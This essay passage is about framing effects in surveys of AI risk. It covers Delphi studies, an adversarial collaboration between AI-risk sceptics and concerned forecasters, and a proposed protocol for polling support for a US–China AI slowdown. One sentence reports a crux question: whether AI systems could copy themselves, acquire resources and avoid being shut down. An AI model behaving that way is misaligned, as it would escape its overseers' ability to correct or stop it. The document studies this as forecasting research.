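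The list also affected which concern ranked first. When the experts chose their three greatest worries, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1% included disinformation and influence, and 21.6% included the loss of a shared sense of reality. The last two are closely related, and if the list had combined them, between 22% and 44% of the experts would presumably have chosen the combined risk. It would have ranked first unless more than three-quarters of the people who chose one of the two had also chosen the other.

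Other parts of the questionnaire had similar effects. Harm to AI systems was one of the 24 risks, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered it. Some experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. They acknowledge that small changes in these definitions could push individual risks above or below 10%.

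To save the experts time, each new round of the procedure started with their previous answers filled in. That made the old answers the default, so some of the stability between rounds could be status quo bias. Giving a random half of the panel blank answers at the start of the second round could have tested this.

A Delphi study can correct misunderstandings, and the panellists' written reasons help to explain their ratings. But when every panellist works from the same categories, their agreement can't show that the categories are good. To test that, researchers would need to give two randomly chosen panels different lists of categories and compare the results.

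### Finding the facts that divide people

Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi study can't settle. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) defines it as a technique in which investigators with clashing models jointly design studies that test their competing predictions. It could reduce framing effects because neither side controls the question, and each has a reason to object to wording that favours the other.

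The most relevant attempt, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

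Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much towards the other. Resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them. So the disagreement did not come mainly from an overlooked argument or from very different expectations for the next few years. Much of it concerned the more distant future, where no test was available.

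They were much closer on a second question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. This question covers more outcomes and a much longer period, so it isn't just a rewording of the first. Still, the choice of question determines whether an audience sees two groups whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold or two groups with similar long-term worries. Starting with the second question could help in a negotiation about AI, as long as nobody claims that it settles the first.

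Adversarial collaboration can fail because it takes a lot of time, the participants may not represent their side, or the evidence that would settle their disagreement may come too late. A government that has to decide about an agreement next year can't wait for evidence that will only arrive in 2100, but it can still ask supporters and opponents what inspection findings would change their minds.

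### A protocol for one question

Suppose a research group wants to know how Americans, or a group of American officials, would answer the question "Should our country support a conditional slowdown?" The following protocol combines parts that researchers have tested separately, but the protocol as a whole is untested.

Everyone first reads the same description:

> The governments of the United States and China would make an agreement that AI companies in both countries would have to obey. Other countries would not be bound by it. For one year, each country would cut the computing power it uses to train its most capable AI models by 30%. Inspectors from both countries would monitor large data centres, and either country could leave if the inspectors found a violation. Without the agreement, both countries would continue with their present plans. Supporters think the extra time would let researchers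 fix dangerous faults. Opponents think that the agreement would delay useful discoveries, such as new medical treatments, and that China might cheat.

The researchers then give a random half of the sample each of these wordings:

> *Race wording:* In the AI race with China, should the United States hold back for a year, as long as China holds back too?
>
> *Joint wording:* Should the United States join China in a year of slower AI development, as long as China keeps to the same limits?

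After recording the first answers, the researchers take everyone through four more steps.

1. Give the best reason against your own answer.
2. Rate four outcomes from 0 to 100: both countries obey the agreement (B); China cheats until inspectors catch it, and the US then returns to full speed (C); the US cheats while China obeys (U); and there is no agreement (N).
3. Estimate the chance that China would obey (p). The screen shows the answer both as a percentage and as odds.
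4. Read the other wording and answer again.

The ratings and the estimate imply an answer of their own. On these figures, the agreement is better than no agreement if

p × B + (1 − p) × C > N

If someone rates both countries obeying (B) at 70, only China cheating (C) at 30, and no agreement (N) at 40, they should support the agreement when they think China is more than 25% likely to obey. Without inspectors, China might cheat undetected and the US might lose its lead. If that lowered C to 0, the threshold would rise to 57%. The rating for only the US cheating (U) shows which game the person has in mind. If U is higher than B, they would want the US to cheat, and they should expect some people in Beijing to think the same way.

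Suppose 46% support the agreement under the race wording and 58% under the joint wording. With about 400 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The other answers help explain it.

| What else differs between the groups | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates of p | One wording changed people's trust in China, although both groups had the same evidence | Show both groups more evidence about inspections and past compliance, then ask for p again |
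| The ratings of the outcomes | The wording changed what people cared about, for example by making China's gains look like American losses | Put people from both groups together to discuss the ratings, and report both results if the gap remains |
| Neither | People responded to the label without connecting it to their own ratings and estimates | Show each person the answer their figures imply, and ask whether they want to change the answer or the figures |

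Several of these explanations could be true at once. People might also adjust their ratings to fit an answer they have already given, so a third group should give their ratings before seeing either wording. If the gap disappears after everyone has read both wordings, that is encouraging, but some people may just be trying to look consistent. The researchers should check whether people who saw the race wording first still give less support than the others.

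The protocol has biases of its own. It treats AI development as a matter between two countries and makes current plans the default. Its ratings from 0 to 100 may look more precise than the opinions behind them. The protocol is also too long for an ordinary phone poll.

When the two wordings produce the same level of support, people who still disagree do so for reasons other than the wording. A supporter with the ratings above might think China is 60% likely to obey, which makes the agreement worth 54 to her, compared with 40 for no agreement. An opponent with the same ratings might put the chance at 20%, which makes the agreement worth 38 to him. They disagree only about whether China would obey, so evidence that inspections work might change his mind. A second opponent might agree with the supporter that the chance is 60%, but rate mutual restraint at 45 and no agreement at 50 because he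 thinks AI will soon cure diseases that kill millions of people. Better inspections would not persuade him, because he would prefer no agreement even if he were certain that China would obey.
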